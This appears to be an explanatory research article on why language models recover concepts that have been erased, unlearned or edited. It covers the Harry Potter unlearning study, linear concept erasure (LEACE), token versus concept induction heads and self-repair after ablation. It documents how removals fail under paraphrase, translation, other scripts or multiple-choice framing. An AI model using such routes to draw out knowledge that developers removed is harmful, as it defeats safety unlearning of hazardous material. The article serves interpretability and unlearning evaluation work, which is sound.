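# How Language Models Recover Erased or Edited Concepts from Surface Form

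## What it means to remove a concept, and what surface form is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It learns facts, names and skills from its training text, and developers sometimes want to remove some of what it learned, such as a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a toxin. Retraining the model without that text would work, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers alter the finished model. Some change its weights, the numbers set during training, and others change its activations, the values the network computes as it runs.

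Models often recover the removed material. One suspected reason is that the edit changes the model but leaves the wording of the question intact, and that wording may be enough for the model to reach the answer another way.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an early and much-tested attempt at Microsoft to make Meta's Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter novels. The original model completed the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger". After about one GPU-hour of further training (the original training had taken more than 184,000), its completion was "a talking cat and a dragon".

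### One prompt through a transformer

Llama 2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split depends on the exact spelling, including spaces. Eldan and Russinovich note that Llama 2 tokenizes "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. This happens before any layer runs, so the embedding of "Harry" is the same whether the sentence is about the wizard or the prince.

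From here on each token position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write its value after layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the token embedding and the other terms are what each layer has added. Attention (Attn) carries information from one position to another. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on every position separately and supplies much of the factual recall. Later layers can write vectors that partly cancel h₀, but no step deletes it. The prompt's tokens stay in the sum all the way up.

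In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts about a subject. They blocked parts of the computation and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. If the Potter prompt follows the usual sequence they found, early MLP layers add information related to Harry Potter at the position of the last subject token, "Potter". Information about the relation, "two best friends", moves to the final position, "are". Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract "Ron" from the information stored at "Potter". When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by as much as 60%.

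Geva and colleagues also measured how much of the subject is present before any layer runs. They took the 50 vocabulary tokens to which a vector points most strongly and calculated the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The averaged token embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, while the vector at the subject's last token scored close to 50% in the upper layers. So the embeddings hold a little of the concept, and the model builds most of it from the tokens across its layers. This account does not fit every prediction or model. The attention step fitted about 70% of the predictions they examined, and according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Qwen models keep factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs.

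At the last layer, the model turns the vector at "are" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The original Llama 2 gave almost all of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione".

### Where four interventions act

Those layers contain a concept representation, a pattern or direction in the activations that stands for Harry Potter. Concept erasure tries to make it unavailable. In the simplest version, the researcher finds a unit vector v for the concept and replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v. If this were done at layer 10 on the Potter prompt, the vector at "Potter" would leave that layer with its Potter component at zero. Researchers can also erase a concept by editing the weights. Barez and colleagues describe a method called PISCES, which looks for features of the concept in the vectors that MLPs write and reverses their sign.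 *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) extends weight erasure to the token embeddings.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. An activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is a difference of averages, which here could be the mean activation on ordinary school stories minus the mean activation on Potter passages. Adding v at one layer would push the continuation towards an ordinary school. When the operator stops adding it, the model behaves as it did before.

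Knowledge editing aims more narrowly to replace one fact with another. The well-known method ROME first adds noise to the prompt's token embeddings so that the model no longer produces the answer. It then restores the clean activation of one MLP at a time, finds the MLP whose restoration brings the answer back most strongly, and makes a small change to that MLP's output matrix. An edit of the Potter prompt might change "Ron" to "Neville" and leave Hogwarts, wands and everything else unchanged.

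Unlearning targets a whole body of data. The developer chooses a forget set, here the Harry Potter novels, and a retain set on which behaviour should stay the same, then changes the weights until the model acts as if it had never seen the forget set. The obvious method is to train on the novels with the objective reversed, so that the model is penalised for correct predictions. Eldan and Russinovich describe two problems with this. When Harry introduces himself in the text, the model unlearns the meaning of "my name is", and if the penalty does lower the probability of "Ron", the model predicts "Hermione" instead.

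The researchers chose generic text for the model to produce in place of Potter-specific text. To do this, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books and marked down every token whose score rose as a result. They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 Potter terms with generic substitutes ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recorded how the original model continued the translated text. Then they trained the model to give those generic continuations after the *original* sentences. They rejected the shortcut of overwriting the embedding of "Harry" with that of "Jon", because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. They argued that the model had to lose the link between Harry Potter and magic, not the name.

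The four labels overlap in practice. Suslik and colleagues use Harry Potter as an example of concept erasure in the weights, which others would call unlearning.

### Surface form and meaning

Surface form is the tokens, spelling, script, language and phrasing used to express a meaning. For example, someone can reword or translate the question "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" and still be asking for the same fact.

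| Variant | Question | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Name the two best friends of Harry Potter. | Word order and a few tokens |
| Other language | ¿Quiénes son los dos mejores amigos de Harry Potter? | Most tokens, though the name survives |
| Other script | हैरी पॉटर के दो सबसे अच्छे दोस्त कौन हैं? (Hindi, which people also type in Latin letters) | Nearly every token, the name included |
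| Multiple choice | Harry Potter's two best friends are (A) Fred and George, (B) Ron and Hermione, (C) Draco and Neville. | The answer, which is now "B" |

The last row matters because training that lowers the probability of "Ron" does nothing to the token "B". Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, count this gap among the main ways unlearning fails to carry over. Models may also handle form and meaning with partly separate mechanisms, since Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy single tokens and others that copy whole words by their meaning.

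### Three ways around a removal

A surface route is any path from the raw tokens to the answer that does not depend on the representation that the developer altered.

In recomputation, a model rebuilds an erased concept from information that the erasure left in place. For example, erasure at layer 10 removes the Potter direction but leaves the tokens "Harry" and "Potter" in the residual stream, and the layers above use them to build the concept again. Similarly, a diner can recover a blacked-out total on a restaurant bill by adding up the prices of the dishes. Geva and colleagues studied intact models, so their work does not show recomputation after erasure, but it does show that layers routinely build concepts from tokens in this way.

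A wording-bound removal fails differently, because it blocks a fact only when the prompt resembles the wording used in training. A model may deflect the question form on which the developer trained it, then supply the same fact when asked to fill in a blank in a sentence.

Sometimes a model can answer a question without the removed knowledge because the wording suggests the answer. The question "Who wrote *The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin*?" contains its own answer. When Eldan and Russinovich asked their altered model where a person should go to take classes on the Dark Arts, it suggested "the Academy of the Dark Arts", a wrong but wizardly-sounding answer that it could have assembled from the question's words. Their scoring set aside completions that looked like lucky guesses. But the altered model also gave "Mudblood" when prompted for the wizarding insult for people of non-magical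 parentage, and that word can't be guessed from the prompt. Guessing differs from the other cases in this group because the removal may have worked perfectly, and the test makes it look less effective than it is.

### Testing whether surface form is the cause

One way to test whether a removal depends on surface form is to keep a question's meaning fixed, change how it is written, and see whether the removal still works. The clearest example so far comes from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 174 language-script pairs and 25 types of paraphrase. The researchers trained a model to forget facts about invented authors using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For a question about one author's usual genre, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same Hindi question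 in native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The answers were in native script in both cases. This is a single question, and the model was already less likely to answer the Latin-letter version correctly before the removal, but a gap that large is hard to explain without reference to form.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar split in Llama 3. After unlearning in English, the model passed a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the facts. It also passed in Spanish, Italian and Latin-letter Hindi, but failed in native-script Hindi. Such a comparison needs translations that keep the meaning. Fluent reviewers checked 400 examples in each language or script and approved between 93% and 99% of them.

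Forgetting can also carry over well to rewordings that the unlearning did not use. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), the gaps for forgotten facts were between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points, while those for facts the model was supposed to keep reached up to 20.7 points. Wording affects a model's answers even when nobody has tried to remove anything, so a fair test must also try every variant on the unaltered model.

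The other approach is to remove the informative tokens. For example, one could ask about the boy who lives in the cupboard under the stairs without naming him. If the unaltered model answers with or without the name, but the altered one answers only when the question includes "Harry Potter", the altered model is relying on the name. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) goes further by keeping the sentence structure of a biomedical passage and replacing its technical words with unrelated ones, so that enzymes become "caravans" and "stalactites". Any effect this text still has on a model must come from its structure, since the content is gone.

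Three rival explanations could account for the same failures. The simplest is incomplete removal, in which the training was too weak or too shallow and almost any question can still draw out the knowledge. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives fair evidence of this in the Harry Potter model. That model scored 77% lower than the original at continuing Potter passages but slightly higher on short-answer trivia. Because trivia is a different form of question, this result alone could equally mean that the removal was tied to particular wording. But the paper also reports that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, identified the right answers to easy questions as accurately in this model as in the original.

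Tests in other languages have given conflicting results for that model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that it answers correctly in Russian, and cites Lynch and colleagues as having seen the same. But Lynch and colleagues found that the forgetting largely held in Spanish and Russian, though they could conclude little because the original Llama 2 was so poor in those languages.

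Redundant copies are harder to rule out as an explanation. Barez and colleagues note that a transformer can store and process the same information in many components, so an intervention may clear one and miss the rest. Lizzo and Heck have direct evidence of something like this. Removing a part of the weights that all the languages shared caused forgetting in every language, whereas removing a language-specific remainder mostly affected that language. This makes their own result and Skow's harder to interpret, because a new script may bypass the removal or may lead the model to a second copy that the removal never touched. The outcome depends on wording in both cases, but each needs a different remedy.

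The last rival explanation is that the intervention targeted the wrong direction. A direction that changes a model's behaviour need not capture the whole concept. Barez and colleagues stress this for refusal, where one direction can switch refusals on and off although other structures may also carry them. Checking the model layer by layer helps distinguish a wrong target from recomputation. If the direction was wrong, the concept should still be readable immediately after the intervention. If the model recomputes the concept, it should be absent at that point and reappear in later layers.

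## How a model can reach an answer through tokens or through meaning

The clearest evidence that models have surface routes comes from copying. A person copying "oane dnn t ephzawfeew" off a leaflet has to copy it letter by letter, but a person copying "the false azure in the windowpane" can read the phrase, remember it and write it out. Feucht and colleagues asked whether language models have the same two options. They took the idea from psychologists who study reading, who describe one route from letters to sounds and another straight to the meanings of words. One patient who lost the first route after a brain injury read CANARY as "parrot".

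### Token heads and concept heads

Each attention layer has many heads, and some of them, called induction heads, copy one token at a time. Suppose that the word "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", has appeared once and that the model has just read a second "w". An earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it. The induction head finds the position marked "w", which holds "ax", and raises the probability that "ax" comes next. This copying doesn't depend on the word's meaning. It also can't turn the French "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because the tokens of the two languages don't line up.

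Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and they looked for a second kind, concept induction heads, that copy a whole word as a unit. Each of their test prompts has two halves. The first is a run of random tokens followed by a concept such as "waxwing". The second repeats the random tokens and stops after the concept's first token, "w". They also made a corrupted version with different random tokens throughout the first half, so that it contains no "waxwing" to copy. They then took one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before the second "w", and pasted it into the corrupted run at the same position. Researchers call this patching. The question was how much the patch raised the probability of "ax" one step later. The average rise over 1,024 names and other subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, is the head's concept copying score:

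$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted, head patched})-P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

Here (l, h) is head h in layer l, C is the set of concepts, and c₂ is a concept's second token. At the patched position the model is about to predict "w", so a head that copies single tokens would pass on "w", which the prompt supplies anyway. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head has already passed on information about the rest of the word.

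The token copying score uses the same procedure with strings of random tokens, R, in place of concepts, and measures the first token of the string:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\Big[P(r_1\mid \text{corrupted, head patched})-P(r_1\mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

The concept heads might simply copy several tokens at a time, whether or not those tokens form a word. Some heads did raise the probability of the second random token, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as the largest effect for real concepts. This held in all four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters). Across heads, the scores for random tokens and for real concepts were uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other three models.

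The two kinds of head attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window", the next token. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, which fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that models gather information about a subject at its last token. In Llama 2, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token at 0.44. These correlations are moderate, and a few heads attend to both tokens.

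If concept heads transmit meaning, their output should work in any language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and patched the output of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had transferred the concept but not the language. A different group of heads, which earlier research had linked to recognising a prompt's task, had the opposite effect for some language pairs. Patching those from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model give the word the second prompt asked for, but in English instead of Russian.

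### Removing one route at a time

To find out what each kind of head does, the researchers ablated heads by replacing each one's output with an uninformative value, its average output on ordinary text, while leaving the rest of the model running. Each test prompt gave a list of ten words, then a second list that translated the words, replaced them with synonyms or antonyms, or repeated them. The model had to supply the last entry in the second list. One version used random tokens instead of words. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

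| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | Accuracy falls | Survives |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Survives |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Survives | Fails |
| Copying English words | Survives | Survives |
| Capitalising English words | Survives | Survives |

A model can't translate without the attention heads that carry meaning, or copy nonsense without the heads that copy tokens. It can still copy English after losing either kind of head, because the other kind can do it.

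With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 began to paraphrase text that it had been copying word for word. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it dropped "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved the mention of the opalescent light to the end. Llama 3, asked to repeat a short Python loop, wrote a one-line list comprehension that does the same thing. It was the only one of the four models whose altered code was still correct. These are single examples, and the number 32 was a compromise, enough to disturb the copying without stopping it.

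The two kinds of head are less clearly separated in the other models. In OLMo 2, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia, removing *token* heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which it should have left intact, and with 32 heads removed the paraphrases were poor. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others. In Llama 2, ablating concept heads harmed translation less when the words were single tokens, perhaps because a token head that copies a word's only token has copied the whole word. The evidence for two routes is therefore strong in the Llama models and suggestive elsewhere. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) adds some support from a model's behaviour on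 novels, where the token route amounts to counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

The translation results show that the model uses the concept heads, but a researcher who ablated them and tested only English copying would see no change and might conclude that it doesn't. When two paths can each produce an answer, removing one has no visible effect, whichever the model normally relies on. Similarly, if a developer deletes a Harry Potter direction and the model can still repeat a list of characters from the prompt, the deletion may have missed its target, or it may have worked perfectly, because repeating a list never required the concept.

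### Compensation after an ablation

In those experiments both routes were available before anyone removed anything. Other researchers have argued that some paths start to matter only after damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect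 it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

The gap came from changes in the later layers. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push the preferred answer down, also pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were largest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off components at random during training, so dropout can't be the general cause, contrary to an earlier suggestion.

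Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and at ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where DE is the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head it could be almost nothing on one token and exceed the original effect on another, so that the model did better without the head.

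Some of this repair came from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Before producing its logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream ends up larger, including whatever already favoured the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30% of the repair on average, though they describe the figure as a rough guide. Repair appeared even in the last layer of one small Pythia model, where rescaling was the only possible cause because no attention or MLP layer came after the head. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes even raised the right answer's logit.

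Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. If the researcher ablates the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. By the formula, the model has repaired 0.7x, although nothing has replaced the head. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely. They also warned that an ablation can put a model in a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

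### The dispute over self-repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation for apparent compensation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what was opposing them. They thus treat the cancelling neuron described earlier as the general case.

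An ordinary ablation can't settle the matter, because it compares only two states, component present and component gone. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead. They had four models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then set a core neuron's activation to

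$$a(\lambda)=m-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ is the difference between them. At λ = 1 the neuron is as it would normally be. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model has read, and at λ = −1 it behaves as if the model had read the other one. At each setting they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

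$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If a component is a backup that responds only to a failure, its contribution should stay constant until the signal gets weak and then rise. If it always opposes the core, its contribution should rise steadily as the signal weakens, giving a straight line with negative γ.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. The lines predicted contributions at intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers then tested GPT-2 small on a task used in much of the early work on self-repair. The model reads a sentence like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". Some of its heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end, and earlier research had labelled others as their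 backups. Ten heads come late enough to respond to the name movers in the core. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, and five of them had been labelled backups. The head with by far the steepest slope was one that other researchers had already identified as a suppressor.

On this account, standard ablations are the same experiment without control over the strength of the intervention. Setting an activation to a value v is equivalent to choosing λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, so the strength varies between pairs of statements and becomes very large when Δ is small. For example, replacing one GPT-2 name mover's output with its average put λ outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover. Some of the erratic behaviour that earlier studies reported could therefore come from the ablation method.

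The evidence has gaps. The main results cover only one task, measured at a single token, and the researchers chose components whose weights were visibly connected to words for truth and falsehood. The response changed smoothly across the intermediate settings, which counts against a sudden switch, but a quadratic curve predicted those settings better than the straight line did. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This figure isn't comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations instead of deleting them, so there was no particular reason to expect the residual stream to shrink. They accept that rescaling matters for real deletions.

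They also do not deny that the model comes to depend on these components. With Gemma's core set to λ = −1, overriding one later neuron removed 31% of the remaining margin in favour of "true" on true statements, even though the same neuron opposed that verdict in the intact model. So the earlier studies' practical finding that an ablation can make an important component look unimportant still holds. The dispute is over whether any component serves as a backup, ready to take over when another is removed.

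*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), published a month later, allows a larger role for backups. It divides repair into released suppression, rescaling and a "backup response" from the remaining components. With ten heads ablated in the larger GPT-2 XL, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and with twenty or more ablated, it was at least twice as large as the released suppression. But this category includes every head and MLP layer except the ablated heads and a set of known suppressors, so an MLP neuron that stopped opposing the answer would count as backup. The result is good evidence that the known suppressors don't account for all of the repair, but weaker evidence that other components take over the lost work.

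Ablating heads one at a time in an intact model doesn't work well for finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one affected the name task, then checked where eight known backups fell. In the intact model, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, little better than chance. After the researchers removed the three main name movers, the figure rose to 94%.

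### Fifteen features and 98% of the answers

The same question arises for features, which are directions in the activations that seem to stand for something recognisable and are closer to what a developer would try to erase. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) looked for features in GPT-2 small on the name task using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a limited number of features. For each of 16 names, Munigety found at least one feature that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the other name in the sentence.

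Ablating one such feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7 logits when the feature corresponded to the right name, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen at once reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still got 98.4% of prompts right, down from 100%. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, because the model has redundant pathways.

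Each of the fifteen ablated features mostly affects one name, so a typical prompt probably lost only one or two that were relevant to its answer. Together, the fifteen accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, while the full set of features accounted for 99.7%. Some of the remaining features may have concerned the name, in which case the ablation was incomplete and the model could have answered without a second pathway. The ablation also applied only to the final position, so later heads could still read the names from earlier in the sentence. Any of the three would leave the model answering correctly, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

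Wording did matter in one of Munigety's further tests. The training prompts had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". When the sentence became "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a drink to", the features fired almost as strongly, but ablating one caused an average drop of 0.42 logits instead of 0.89. An activation that reliably indicates a concept may therefore be a poor place to remove it, and how poor can depend on the phrasing. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a related mismatch in a small model with redesigned MLP layers. The model used certain features but could do without any one of the units that tracked them.

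### Redundancy is not always a surface route

Most of these experiments don't show that the surviving path runs through tokens. In the Chinchilla study, the prompt about Honus Wagner doesn't contain the word "baseball". A later attention layer that helps produce the word is probably using facts the model has already recalled about Wagner, which would make it a second path through meaning. In the name task, the answer appears in the prompt, so a head could copy it. But the studies of backup heads and name features didn't test whether the surviving path used the token or the person's identity.

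The copying experiments could distinguish the two routes because they included tasks that only one route can perform. Without its concept heads, Llama 2 fails at translation but still copies English words, so the copying must rely on something other than those heads. The token heads can copy these words, as they do with nonsense.

A token head can copy only what is already in the text. If a user pastes in a page that names Ron and Hermione, a model could repeat the names even if a developer had thoroughly removed its knowledge of the novels. If the user only asks who Harry Potter's best friends are, neither name is in the text to copy, so the model would have to recompute them. Experiments on copying can't show whether that happens.

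## Linear concept erasure and how later layers rebuild the concept

Concept erasure can test for recomputation more directly than copying can. A researcher removes a concept at one layer, checks that it is gone there, and then looks for it in later layers. However, the best-understood erasure methods guarantee only that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, cannot detect the concept. Later layers also compute nonlinear functions, so they may be able to recover the concept from information that a linear probe misses.

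### What a linear eraser guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) defines what linear erasure guarantees. Let X be an activation vector and Z the concept label, such as a word's part of speech, written as a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. X *linearly guards* Z if no linear predictor, b + AX, does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss (the usual training losses are convex). For instance, if 60% of the words are nouns, a linear probe can do no better than answer "60% noun" every time.

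This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between X and Z, so it can be checked without trying every predictor, which would be impossible. Suppose first that every class has the same mean activation. Then the probe's average prediction for nouns, b + A·E[X | noun], equals its average prediction for verbs, b + A·E[X | verb]. Under a convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least as large as the loss of that class's average prediction, by Jensen's inequality. So always giving that shared average prediction, without using X, would do no worse than the probe.

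The argument also runs the other way. Suppose that a constant guess is the best available under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Then no small change to A can help, so the slope of the loss at A = 0 must be zero. For class i, with frequency pᵢ, that slope is

$$E[(p_i - Z_i)X] = p_i\big(E[X]-E[X\mid Z=i]\big)$$

and it vanishes only if the mean for class i equals the overall mean. The covariance is the same quantity with the sign reversed:

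$$\text{Cov}(X,Z_i)=E[XZ_i]-E[X]\,p_i=p_i\big(E[X\mid Z=i]-E[X]\big)$$

Linear guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance are therefore equivalent. An eraser only has to make the class means equal, so individual nouns can still look different from individual verbs.

LEACE does this with the smallest possible edit:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-E[X])$$

The term x − E[X] is the activation's distance from the overall mean. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then projects the result onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between X and Z. This keeps only the part that lies along the directions in which the class means differ. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. The covariance between the edited activation and Z is Σ − W⁺PWΣ, which is zero because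 P leaves WΣ unchanged. Among all edits that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant, this one makes the covariance zero with the smallest average squared change to x. If the activations are already white and the concept has two values, the formula removes the component along the line between the two class means, much like the projection h − (v·h)v.

Belrose and colleagues tested linear concept erasure on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. After they erased gender, the accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to chance, while a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

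Even a small edit to erase one concept can damage another that shares its direction. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Two of its features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the network's detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

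### Recomputation in two features

The smallest example of recomputation has two features. Suppose x₁ is +1 if a sentence's subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and x₂ is the same for the verb. The concept to erase is whether the subject and verb agree. This is the product x₁x₂, which is +1 for "the kids walk" and −1 for "the kids walks". Assume all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common.

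The covariance between x₁ and the concept is E[x₁·x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₁x₂]. Since x₁² is always 1, the first term is E[x₂], which is zero, and the second term is also zero. The same holds for x₂, so Σ is zero and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. No linear probe can do better than chance on these activations, so the concept is already perfectly erased by the definition above.

The next layer can nevertheless compute the concept with two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

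| x₁ | x₂ | Concept x₁x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | Sum of both units, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The two units together compute |x₁ + x₂|, and |x₁ + x₂| − 1 equals the product in every row. A linear probe on this layer would find the concept without error, although one on the layer below finds nothing.

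Even if LEACE is applied again at the new layer, a later layer can recover the concept. The mean of the two units is (1, 1) when subject and verb agree and (0, 0) when they don't, and LEACE removes this difference. It moves (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.5), (0, 2) to (−0.5, 1.5) and (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Both class means are then (0.5, 0.5), so linear probes fail again. But the two coordinates still differ by 2 when the words agree and by 0 when they don't, so taking the absolute value of their difference recovers the concept.

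A real activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and it usually gives later layers a simpler signal to use, the identity of the word. LEACE can give nouns and verbs the same average activation while the activations for "dog" and "run" remain far apart. A later MLP that detects "dog" can then write the noun feature back into the residual stream.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a concept can be recovered from word identity even after exactly the right direction has been erased. In the paper's toy language, the verb "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. One axis encodes grammatical number and the other encodes which verb it is. After the number axis is deleted, all 0.88 bits of information about number remain, because number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing that information would also require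 deleting the verb's identity. Real words are rarely tied so strictly to one concept, but "Hogwarts" is nearly as good a clue to Harry Potter as "go" is to the singular in this language.

### Part of speech in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT rebuilds part-of-speech information after it is erased. They erased it from one layer and trained new linear probes on every layer above. When the word itself was in the input, the later layers recovered most of the erased information. After erasure at any of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points below their usual accuracy. The loss was 16.57 to 46.39 points after erasure in the upper part of the network, where fewer layers remained to rebuild the information.

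The researchers then masked the word, so BERT had to infer its part of speech from the rest of the sentence. Early erasure now did lasting damage, and probes on the later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after erasure at the second layer.

This is what we would expect if later layers were rebuilding part of speech from the word. It is the most direct evidence of its kind here, but it has two weaknesses. With the word masked, the model recovered better from erasure in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which reading the word's identity can't explain. Elazar and colleagues also warn against comparing the masked and visible conditions directly, because they removed different numbers of dimensions in each.

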